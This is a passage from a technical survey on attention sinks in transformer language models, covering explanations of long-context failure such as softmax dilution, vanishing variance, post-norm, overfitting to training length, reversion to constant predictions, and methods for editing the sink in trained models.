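No one seems to have published either experiment. Wertheimer and colleagues mention adding artificial sink tokens as a possible remedy but did not try it. Evicting the first tokens harms Llama 2 7B far more than Falcon 7B, which suggests an easier, though less decisive, check. If sink loss causes the collapse on long texts, Falcon should also degrade much less than Llama 2 at the same multiple of its training length.

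## Other explanations of failure on long inputs

Some models fail on long texts that contain no unfamiliar rotations, so researchers have looked for other causes in softmax, the size of attention's output, and training. The sink has no special role in these explanations, but several predict that it will lose attention weight, which makes it harder to tell whether that loss causes the failure.

### Dilution

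Softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so each token's share tends to shrink as a text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable if scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, then on a text of n tokens:

αᵢⱼ ≤ e^δ / n

If the attention logits are bounded, every attention weight, including the sink's, approaches zero as the input length n grows. Such a bound exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. Attention only averages value vectors, so a longer text cannot make the vectors grow without limit.

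Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 against 4,096 other keys with equal scores. Its score must be ln(4 × 4,096), or 9.7, higher than theirs. If that lead stays the same while the number of keys grows, the sink loses most of its weight:

| Other keys | Sink weight |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.8 |
| 16,384 | 0.5 |
| 65,536 | 0.2 |

The sink would keep an attention weight of 0.8 only if its logit lead over the other tokens grew by ln 4, or about 1.4, each time the text became four times as long.

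The text length at which the bound matters depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B. At that length, a head with the average δ can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. The largest δ was 14.78, for which the bound has no effect until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. Dilution should therefore affect some heads at much shorter lengths than others.

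Dilution can cause failure even in a model with no attention sink. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. They then sharpened the softmax whenever attention was too spread out, without retraining, but accuracy rose only to 57.7% on 1,024 items and 14.0% on 16,384. Sharpening helps only if the correct item already has one of the highest scores, and in large sets a wrong item often scores higher.

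### Does dilution explain failures in language models?

If dilution alone weakened the sink, its weight would decline steadily with length, with no sudden change at the training length. A sink weight of 0.8 at 1,024 tokens would fall to 0.33 at 8,192. Wertheimer and colleagues found no such decline in Llama 3 8B up to its training length of 8,192 tokens, and they traced the later fall to rotation, not to the additional keys. The model may increase the sink's lead as the text grows, or the lead may be so large that extra keys hardly matter. With a lead of 15, a sink would keep 98% of the attention against 65,536 keys.

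Dilution and rotation also differ in how they affect the ratio between the sink's weight and an ordinary token's. Adding keys reduces the weights of all existing tokens by the same factor, so dilution leaves the ratio unchanged. Rotation changes the scores, so the ratio should fall.

Restoring familiar positions can recover much of the lost accuracy without reducing the number of keys. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Qwen3 models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without retraining. The method keeps normal positions for the nearest 2,048 tokens and divides more distant positions by the smallest whole number that brings them within the trained range. It raised the 8B model's average RULER score over six text lengths from 73.1 to 86.7. Since the method changes nothing up to 32,000 tokens, the whole gain comes from the two longer lengths, where scores rose by about 41 points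 on average. Dilution cannot explain the part of the loss that was recovered with the same number of keys, but a drop in the sink's weight can, because the method would also protect that weight.

In contrast, dilution seems to be a major cause of failure in one model that Hu and colleagues trained with full attention and HoPE, the encoding that avoids unfamiliar rotations. They measured the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, average entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07, equivalent to an even spread over about 85 tokens and then about 1,180. They then multiplied the query at each position p beyond 8,192 by:

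1 + 0.1 × ln(p / 8,192)

This restored much of the model's accuracy without retraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text contained one hidden item and when the model had to find one of several.

| Text length | One item, unscaled | One item, scaled | Several items, unscaled | Several items, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 99 | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| 32K | 75 | 100 | 4 | 97 |
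| 64K | 1 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| 128K | 0 | 98 | 0 | 48 |

The recovery is strong evidence that spread-out attention caused the failure, but scaling also strengthens the sink, as it does in RoPE-ID. If the sink's lead is 10, multiplying it by this factor adds ln(p / 8,192), which keeps the sink's weight constant when the other keys have equal scores. The test proposed earlier, which restores only the sink's weight, would show whether the sink is the main problem in this model.

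### Length or competition

One token that competes strongly for attention can take more of it than a thousand tokens that compete weakly. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gave small models a sentence that assigned a four-digit code to a noun, surrounded it with other text, and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar sentences about codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

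Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same noun a different code. These conflicts exaggerate the effect of competition, because nothing in the text showed which code was correct and any reader would have had to guess. On texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such conflicts, the five models were right 97–100% of the time.

Across about 126,000 trials, the attention remaining on the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while text length explained only 2–8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these are correlations. The texts also stayed within each model's context window, so the results do not cover inputs that exceed it.

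One of Liu's controls is more informative about the sink. It hid the neutral filler from attention but kept the first tokens visible and all position numbers unchanged. This left the sink in place without competition from the filler. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens still fell to 48–54%, compared with 96–99% when the filler was visible. Liu attributes the drop to large position gaps that were absent from training. The sink may also have become too strong. If a model increases the sink's lead on long texts to offset dilution, that lead would be too large once the filler was hidden and few keys competed with the sink. This is speculation, because Liu did not measure the sink's weight separately.

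*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also attributes long-context failure mainly to dilution. Attention to the target text and accuracy both fell as the context grew, and further training on the input raised both. *FocuSFT* (2026) instead treats the sink as part of the problem because it takes too much attention. After standard fine-tuning on conversations, only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of a 4,096-token sample, and the sink took most of the rest. A modified training method raised the content's share to 41.4%. Wertheimer and colleagues argue the opposite, that the sink gets too little attention on long texts. Lowering the sink's weight in a model that is already failing on a long text would test the two explanations. Performance should improve if the sink takes too much attention and get worse if it gets too little.

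### Vanishing variance

When a head spreads its attention over more tokens, its output also varies less from one text to another. If the head gives equal weight to n independent values, each with variance σ², its output has variance σ²/n. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proves that, for any fixed query, the variance of a softmax head's output approaches zero as the input gets longer, provided that the tokens are independent, the vocabulary is finite and the values average zero. Later layers then receive inputs closer to the average than any they received in training.

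Real text does not meet these conditions, but the variance still falls. Li, Boduljak and Zhou measured one entry of the first attention layer's output in Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 inputs at each length. With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as predicted. The standard deviation also fell clearly with ordinary sentences and the model's usual position encoding.

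To test whether this harms performance, they trained one-layer models on inputs of up to 16 items. One task was to find the largest item, and the other was to look up a value in a dictionary. Some models applied layer normalisation to the attention output, which gives each vector a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. The table shows accuracy averaged over 100 training runs.

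| Items | Largest item, standard | Largest item, normalised | Dictionary, standard | Dictionary, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Normalisation helped consistently, but by at most six percentage points at the lengths tested. The shrinking size of the output therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure. Normalisation can enlarge a weak signal, but it cannot recover differences between items that averaging has blurred. The models were very simple, with one head and no residual connection.

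Losing the sink has the opposite effect on the size of the output. In the earlier example, a text 16 times as long reduces the sink's weight from 0.8 to 0.2. The weight on the rest of the text rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes the output four times as large if the sink's value is close to zero. Averaging over 16 times as many independent tokens divides the standard deviation of the average by four. The two effects cancel, so the size of the output could look normal even though both problems are present.

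Researchers would therefore have to measure the sink's weight and the variance of the other tokens' average separately. The measurement in Llama 3.2 covers only the first layer. In Llama 2, the massive activations that mark the sink first appear in the second layer, so if Llama 3.2 is similar, the measurement is weak evidence about heads with a strong sink.

### Post-norm

Most current models apply normalisation before each attention layer, while post-norm models apply it afterwards. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) derived a case in which post-norm should directly counteract dilution. In that case, the model reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not in the list.

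One analysis covers a one-layer model that attends equally to all s tokens in its input. Each token lowers its own score as a prediction, but softmax divides this effect by s. If every absent token outscores every present token by more than C on lists of one and two tokens, and the sizes of these differences meet a further condition, a theorem guarantees a margin of 2C/s on longer lists. If C is 10, the guaranteed margin is 1 at 20 tokens, which could leave a present token with more than a third of the probability of an absent one.

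The factor 1/s appears in both the attention output and its root mean square, so dividing the first by the second removes it. Zsámboki and colleagues report that post-norm improved length generalisation on this task, on finding a maximum, and on several artificial languages. The theoretical model has no BOS token and attends equally to everything, so a sink does not cause its loss of precision.

Post-norm could cause a new problem in a model with sinks. If every head in a layer switched off at once, their combined output would be nearly zero, and normalisation would enlarge it to an ordinary size. This problem seems manageable, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost the same sink rate when they normalised both before and after each block. Testing those models on longer texts would help show whether the main problem is the output's size or the loss of the sink. The extra normalisation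 should help in the first case, but much less in the second, because it cannot separate unwanted content from the rest of the output.

### Collapse under every position encoding

*Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* compares models that use rotary encodings with different frequencies and models with no position encoding, all trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Every rotary model's accuracy at retrieving a hidden word fell to zero at 3,072 tokens. Models without position encoding did little better, though one of the six training runs kept 11.2% accuracy. Perplexity worsened much less. In the standard rotary model with 160 million parameters, it was only 1.7 times higher at twice the training length.

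In the rotary models with about 410 million parameters, the correct word's median rank among the predictions worsened from 2.5–6 at 2,048 tokens to about 8,400–9,500 at 3,072 tokens. Random ranking would put it at about 25,000.

The paper also examined attention in one training run of the 160-million-parameter models. Normalised entropy is 0 when all attention goes to one token and 1 when it is evenly spread. At the layer responsible for retrieval, it rose from 0.54 at 2,048 tokens to 0.85 at 3,072 and 0.90 at 4,096. In the model with the modified frequencies, the largest share of attention on the hidden sentence in any layer fell from 0.073 at 2,048 tokens to 0.004 at 3,072.

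Dilution cannot explain such a sudden change. If the scores stayed the same, adding 50% more tokens would only reduce a share of 0.073 to about 0.05. The paper attributes the collapse to queries and keys that were not trained for longer texts.

Losing the sink would produce much the same entropy. A head that gives 55% of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 2,048 tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.54. At 3,072 tokens, an entropy of 0.85 would mean the sink's share had fallen to about 21%. The extra tokens alone would have reduced it only to 45%, giving an entropy of about 0.64. The figures are compatible with sink failure but do not establish it, because the paper does not report attention to the first token. It also gives no entropy figures for the models without position encoding, so their collapse could have a different cause.

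Attention can also stay concentrated but miss the relevant text. Hu and colleagues compared NSA and HiLS, two sparse attention methods that select a fixed number of text blocks for each query, using HoPE in both. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, attention entropy changed by only 0.31 for NSA and 0.20 for HiLS, compared with 2.64 for full attention. But at 32,000 tokens, NSA retrieved a single hidden item only 25% of the time, while HiLS retrieved it every time.

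The difference lay in which blocks they selected. At 64,000 tokens, at least one layer ranked a block containing the hidden item first in 10% of cases for NSA, compared with 98% for HiLS. The sink explains little of this failure, since a stable sink would not help a model that selects the wrong blocks.

### Overfitting to the training length

Further training can also make a model worse on long texts while improving it on texts of its training length. Hu and colleagues saw this in a version of HiLS without position encoding, trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score on three retrieval and tracking tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Over the same period, small networks trained to predict a token's position from its vector became more accurate. The model may therefore have learned to depend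 on position in a way that works only within the training length.

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, found a similar pattern in transformers with 400 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. With weight decay, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 of about 80,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the RULER score on longer texts peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. These figures come from the best of three runs in each condition.

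They also tried averaging the parameters of several checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training. They used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, at a stage when it had been trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Some of its layers use rotary embeddings and others have no position encoding. To avoid unfamiliar rotations, they limited the rotary layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the percentage of hidden items the model retrieved without additional training.

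| Checkpoints averaged | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 41.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 97.2 | 66.4 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 80.4 | 68.2 | 2.2 |

Averaging restored up to 68.2% of retrieval at twice the training length, but only with some loss of accuracy within the training length. On all 13 RULER tasks, the score at 8,000 tokens rose only from 0.5 to at most 13.8, while the score at 4,000 fell from 83.4 to 61.6.

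Dropout, which randomly sets entries of a vector to zero during training, worked much better. Vasylenko and colleagues trained the same model on another billion tokens, still in texts of 4,096 tokens. With 30% dropout just before the layers' matrix multiplications, it retrieved every hidden item on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Its RULER score at 8,000 tokens was 50.6, compared with 1.1 after the same training without dropout, but its score at 4,000 tokens fell from 83.5 to 74.1.

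The position of the dropout step mattered. With dropout in its usual place, before normalisation, retrieval reached only 82.2% at 8,000 tokens and 6.2% at 16,000. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that dropout there changes the size of the vector during training, so normalisation scales the vector differently in training than in use.

Sinks cannot be the only thing that overfits, because Mamba2 showed the same pattern, and it carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of using softmax attention. Further training with dropout raised Mamba2's retrieval at 16,000 tokens from zero to 100%, while the same training without dropout had no effect.

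In SmolLM3, however, the sink may still be involved. On texts longer than 4,096 tokens, the sliding window removes the first token from view in the rotary layers, much as eviction does. All training texts fit within the window, so the model never trained without that token in view. Dropout could have reduced the model's dependence on that token by sometimes deleting the few large entries that mark a sink. Weight decay may also matter, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found fewer sinks in a model trained without it. Vasylenko and colleagues did not measure sinks in any of these models.

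Comparing the sink weights of SmolLM3 versions trained with and without dropout would help separate the explanations. If both versions lost the same share of attention to their sinks at 8,000 tokens but only the one without dropout failed, that loss would not be enough to cause the failure. The version trained with dropout could still have learned to tolerate the loss, which could be tested by blocking attention to the remaining sinks on short texts. If this did much less damage to that version than to the other, overfitting to length would partly consist of learning to depend on a sink.

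## When constants outweigh the input: reversion to a fixed prediction

In the failures described so far, the token that supplies a constant goes missing, multiplies or loses attention. A network can also fail when its constants are intact. If unusual inputs produce a weak signal, the constants make up most of the output, and the network gives much the same answer to all such inputs. There is good evidence for this failure in image networks, but no one has shown that attention sinks cause it in language models.

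### The best prediction without seeing the input

Suppose a network had to give the same answer to every input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the best such answer the optimal constant solution. It is the fixed output f with the lowest average loss on the training labels y₁ to y_N:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

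The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the solution depends only on the labels and the loss function L. For example, a set of animal photographs might contain 70% dogs, 20% cats and 10% horses. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best fixed prediction is those frequencies, which gives an average loss of 0.80. Predicting a third for each animal would give a loss of 1.10, and predicting a dog with 98% confidence would give about 1.40. With squared error, the best fixed prediction is the average label. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the labels.

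Kang and colleagues hypothesised that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, revert to this solution as inputs become less like the training data. They tested this with these three kinds of loss on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They scored how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. For all three losses, and for both images and text, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution as the score rose.

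Unusual inputs might make every output smaller. A classifier with small outputs gives similar probabilities to all classes, which looks like reversion if the classes are equally common. However, the networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances for unusual inputs, which smaller outputs would not explain.

The evidence from DistilBERT, the only transformer tested, is weaker. To increase the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the unusual test set. Classifiers tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring predictions closer to the class frequencies.

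There were also exceptions among the image models. Adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a classifier, moved predictions further from the optimal constant solution. Networks that estimated age from faces reverted on blurred photographs but not on those with impulse noise (scattered specks). They predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because they mistook the uneven texture for wrinkles.

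### How biases take over

A layer computes Wx + b before its nonlinear step. In networks trained on three image datasets, Kang and colleagues found that Wx shrank in the later layers as inputs became more unusual, while b stayed the same. If Wx falls from 10 to 1 and b is 2, the bias's share of the sum rises from a sixth to two-thirds. Wx shrank because W responds strongly to only a few directions, and unusual inputs produced vectors that lay largely outside them. When Kang and colleagues set Wx to zero at a late layer, leaving only the biases, the network's output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

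"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" proves that, in a simplified class of deep networks with one bias in the last layer, the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes average training loss.

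They did not repeat this analysis on a transformer. DistilBERT has stored biases and also receives special tokens with every input, so either could cause its reversion.

The explanation cannot apply unchanged to Llama, which has no bias vectors. If the vectors entering its last layers were zero, its output scores would be zero too, and every token would be equally likely. The optimal constant solution for a language model instead gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. To revert to those frequencies, Llama would need a constant from another source, possibly a sink token.

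### A blind guess in Llama 2

Llama 2 can fall back on a fixed guess, at least after fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7B model on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while in the other, half were B and half were C.

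On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C. Answers to familiar questions were evenly spread in both training sets, so the second model's fallback was the best constant prediction for unfamiliar questions, not for the training set as a whole.

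Reversion to a fixed prediction need not involve a fading input signal. In another experiment, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions did so more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, showed no such trend. The first model may have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions, which requires information from the input. The experiments tested only behaviour, so they do not show which part of the model produces the guess.

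### Networks that diverge or level off elsewhere

Some networks' outputs keep changing outside the training range instead of reverting to a fixed value. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of networks with ReLU and GELU activations continued roughly along straight lines. At x = 200, the GELU network's output was about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. The output of a network with sigmoid activations levelled off near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other.

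Rocha and colleagues conclude that regression networks diverge if they have few inputs and no normalisation. They argue that softmax outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs make convergence to a constant more likely, and cite Kang and colleagues' experiments as the evidence.

A bounded output can still differ from the optimal constant solution. For x² between −3 and 3, the optimal constant is the average, 3, which is far below the sigmoid network's two plateaus. A softmax classifier cannot give a class more than 100%, but it can approach 100% for the wrong class, moving further from the class frequencies.

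When transformers learn from examples in the prompt, their predictions can also level off at the wrong value. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer models to read pairs of x and g(x) for an unknown polynomial g and predict g(x) at a new x. In training, x and the polynomial's coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The examples determine the polynomial exactly, so least squares solves the task at any scale. The table shows the transformers' mean squared error on straight lines with larger coefficients.

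| Range of test coefficients | Standard model | Trained without final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 |

The error grows partly because the correct answers are larger. But in the last row, the standard model's error was 65% of the error from always answering zero.

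When the new x moved far outside the training range, predictions settled at one fixed limit for large positive values and another for large negative values, regardless of the examples in the prompt. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values. They proved that normalising the last layer's output bounds the prediction, because the normalised vector has a maximum length. Models trained without the final normalisation did no better, so the bound was not masking a correct answer.

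They also found that attention narrowed as x grew, until the first layer effectively used fewer than two tokens on average. For a simplified attention layer, they proved that the output approaches xa + b when x is very large, where a does not depend on the values of the examples. After normalisation, xa would dominate and the examples would lose their influence. But making attention less concentrated did not help. Neither attention nor final normalisation is necessary for the failure, since a network without either also failed, with an error of 41.92 in the widest range.

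The boundary values at which these models stop responding to the input are not the optimal constant solution. The training targets are symmetric around zero, so the best constant under squared error is zero. In versions with a nonlinear encoder and decoder, the estimated boundary values were −0.389 and 0.146 for straight lines, and −2.385 and 1.681 for polynomials of degree five.

### Stored constants and bias tokens

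A stored bias adds its full vector to every output, so its influence grows whenever the rest of the output shrinks. A sink's contribution also depends on how much attention it gets. In a head with one sink, the sink adds αᵢₛvₛ and the rest of the text adds (1 − αᵢₛ)cᵢ, as derived earlier. If the content average cᵢ shrinks to zero, only αᵢₛvₛ remains, which is also close to zero if the sink has little weight or a short value vector. The sink's part is longer than the content's part only if:

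αᵢₛ‖vₛ‖ > (1 − αᵢₛ)‖cᵢ‖

If vₛ is a tenth as long as cᵢ, the sink weight must exceed 0.91. If cᵢ then shrinks by half, the weight only needs to exceed 0.83.

Unlike a stored parameter, a token's contribution can disappear when the input changes. When Barbero and colleagues removed BOS from Gemma 7B, the model became more sensitive to a one-word edit, which is the opposite of reverting to a fixed prediction. Long inputs can also reduce the attention weight on the sink, so its constant contribution may shrink along with the content's. A sink is therefore most likely to outweigh the input when the text has a familiar length but unfamiliar content, because the sink could keep its weight while few other keys match the query.

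Gu and colleagues proved that when a text repeats a single token, all the copies have identical hidden states in models with rotary or no position encoding. Every value vector in a head is therefore the same, and the head outputs that vector whatever its attention weights. In Llama and Mistral, all the copies have massive activations, which make this vector nearly the same whichever token is repeated. Attention in the affected layers then adds almost nothing but a constant.

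The sink rate misses this. Kiya and colleagues found a rate of zero on such texts in all five models they tested, but inserting one different token raised it to 68–80% in Llama 2 7B.

### Do sinks dominate the output on unusual inputs?

On ordinary text, the sink usually contributes little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token's weighted value vector adds in the direction of the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received a large share of attention but contributed very little. Its value vector pointed slightly away from the others, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, so it cancelled part of their contribution. Perplexity rose steadily as they shrank this vector towards zero, so the model uses it. Fu and colleagues found that removing it barely mattered in several models, so its importance may vary from model to model.

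Sinks can dominate the output in some architectures. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in full-attention models that process images and text together, sinks in the image received 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the length of the output vector. In Gemma 4's sliding-window layers, which cannot reach the sink in the text, the image sinks' contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the output vector. These measurements do not include a comparison of ordinary and unusual inputs, but the same method could be used to make one.

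In the closest study of language models, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish false answers from correct ones using the attention that sinks receive. In the two examples they plotted, the most useful layers were those where the length of the attention output differed most between false and correct answers. They suggest that sinks with long value vectors make the model rely on prior expectations instead of the prompt, but acknowledge that they have not shown causation. A model can also give a false answer to an ordinary question, without any distribution shift. Many of the lower-ranked sinks were in the generated answer, where they may carry content.

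Unusual content does not reliably strengthen the sink. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, compared real text with random tokens in six small models. On real text of at least eight tokens, adding BOS did not reduce attention to the first position in any model with a clear result. On random tokens, adding BOS reduced that attention in some models at every length. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found slightly fewer sinks on random tokens in Llama 3 8B.

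A sink can in principle supply a fixed prediction. In D'Angelo and colleagues' induction head, BOS does this when the current context has no earlier match. But no study seems to have measured whether sink contributions dominate a large language model's output on unusual inputs, so the link between sinks and reversion to a constant is a conjecture.

To test whether the constant comes from the sink, researchers could use texts of equal length with increasingly unfamiliar content and measure both the sink's share of each head's output and how close the predictions come to the token frequencies in the training data. If predictions approached those frequencies while the sink's share stayed the same or fell, the constant would have to come from somewhere else.

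## Editing the sink in a trained model

Researchers can test what a sink does by changing it in a trained model and leaving nearly everything else alone. They have scaled the attention it receives, filled it with information from the prompt, removed the heads that attend to it most, and moved its role to a new token. They have mostly aimed to raise scores or shrink models, and have mostly tested their edits on standard benchmarks. A gain on those benchmarks does not show that an edit makes a model more robust to distribution shift.

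### What each edit tests

As derived earlier, a head with one sink outputs αᵢₛvₛ + (1 − αᵢₛ)cᵢ, where vₛ is the sink's value vector and cᵢ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Suppose the sink weight αᵢₛ is 0.80 and vₛ is zero. The table shows how different edits change this head's output and what worse model performance after each edit would mean.

| Edit | Output | What worse performance would mean |
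|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20cᵢ | – |
| Delete the sink | 1.00cᵢ | The model needs the sink's vector, a place for spare attention, or both |
| Replace its key and value with their averages over many inputs | about 0.20cᵢ | The model uses differences in the sink between inputs |
| Set only its value to zero | 0.20cᵢ | The model uses the vector the sink adds |
| Halve its weight, then rescale all weights to sum to 1 | 0.33cᵢ | The model needs a particular balance between sink and text |
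| Move its role to another token | 0.20cᵢ | The sink's position or original content matters |
| Remove the whole head | 0 | The model needs what the head takes from the text |

Deleting an attention sink can enlarge a head's output even when the sink itself added nothing to it. So if a model collapses after its first tokens are evicted from the cache, that doesn't show that it needs their content.

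Replacing a sink with its mean across inputs removes only the variation between inputs, so other tokens can still attend to it. Llama 2 still performed well when its massive activations were set to their means, but not when they were set to zero.

Redirecting attention leaves the sink token in place but changes how much attention it receives. If the model still performs well, it may not need the token to receive that much attention, or another token may have become the sink. Researchers therefore also need to check which tokens now receive the redirected attention.

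### Scaling attention to the first token

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, multiply the first token's attention weight by a factor γ and rescale all the weights to sum to 1:

αᵢₛ′ = γαᵢₛ / D and αᵢⱼ′ = αᵢⱼ / D, where D = 1 + (γ − 1)αᵢₛ

Changing γ keeps the other tokens' attention weights in the same proportions, although the paper describes a γ below 1 as sharpening attention to the rest of the text and a γ above 1 as flattening it. If the sink's value is close to zero, the edit therefore only makes the head's output larger or smaller. With a sink weight of 0.80, doubling γ multiplies the output by 0.56, and setting γ to 0.6 multiplies it by 1.47. With a sink weight of 0.05, doubling γ reduces the output by only 5%, so the edit mainly affects heads that are largely switched off.

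Whether it was better to increase or decrease attention to the first token depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing it improved the classification of film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), while decreasing it improved answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and to logic questions. Scaling attention to the second, third, middle or last token instead gave smaller and less consistent gains. Changes in the first 21 of the model's 32 layers usually helped more than changes in the later ones.

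When Han and colleagues raised γ to 1.5 in one head at a time, accuracy rose for some heads and fell for others. Their full method uses 500 labelled examples per task to find which kind of head is more common, then scales the 40% of heads that respond most strongly. The table shows average accuracy on seven classification tests and seven multiple-choice tests.

| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Classification | Multiple choice |
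|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| γ = 2 in every head | 62.2% | 58.6% |
| γ = 0.6 in every head | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Best γ for each test, every head | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Best γ for each test, selected heads | 71.4% | 61.5% |

No single setting helped everywhere, so the problem is not simply that the model puts too much or too little attention on its sink. Much of the gain in classification may come from correcting the form of the answers. The unmodified model scored 44.6% on a two-label test and 14.0% on a six-label test, both below chance, and it sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". On BoolQ, the edit raised accuracy from 69.6% to 82.4%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the unmodified model reached 83.4%, and the edit added only 1.6 points. On film reviews, the edit corrected more than 80% of the errors in which the model had been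 less than 50% confident, but almost none of its most confident errors.

The model tended to repeat a single answer when γ was close to zero, which almost blocks the first token, and failed to follow complex instructions when γ was very large.

*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) describes an earlier method that moves some attention from sinks in the middle of the input to other tokens, but does not reduce attention to the first token. Moving this attention does not always help. In Han and colleagues' comparison, it raised average classification accuracy only from 59.7% to 60.1% and lowered BoolQ accuracy from 69.6% to 58.6%.

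Han and colleagues tested some mild shifts. They inserted up to 300 irrelevant tokens after the first token and kept the heads and factors they had already chosen. On film reviews, the unmodified model's score fell from 73.2% to 32.0%, while the edited model's fell only from 91.6% to 85.4%. On three other tests, both versions lost 1 to 4 points. The gains also persisted when the researchers removed or reworded the instructions. However, 300 extra tokens are far too few to cause the failures that occur beyond the training length.

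The same edit could implement the test proposed earlier, which restores only the sink's weight on a long text. Multiplying the weight by γ before rescaling is equivalent to adding ln γ to the sink's score. Raising the weight from 0.01 back to 0.80 would take a γ of about 400, whereas the sample outputs in *ZeroTuning* use values of up to 4.

### Letting BOS take in the prompt

Scaling changes how much attention the sink gets but not what it contains. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes its content by lifting the causal mask for BOS in one layer while the model reads the prompt. BOS normally has the same vector for every prompt, but with the mask lifted it averages the values of all the prompt's tokens. Every other token keeps its normal mask, and generation proceeds as usual.

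The baseline is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Each edit was added to that same prompt. The table shows average accuracy on four tests per model, but one of the text tests, QuAC, is scored by how many words the answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model | Input | Prompt only | First-token scaling | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
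| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Images and text | 72.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Images and text | 77.3% | 74.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images and text | 67.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Images and text | 72.7% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 56.2% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text | 68.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

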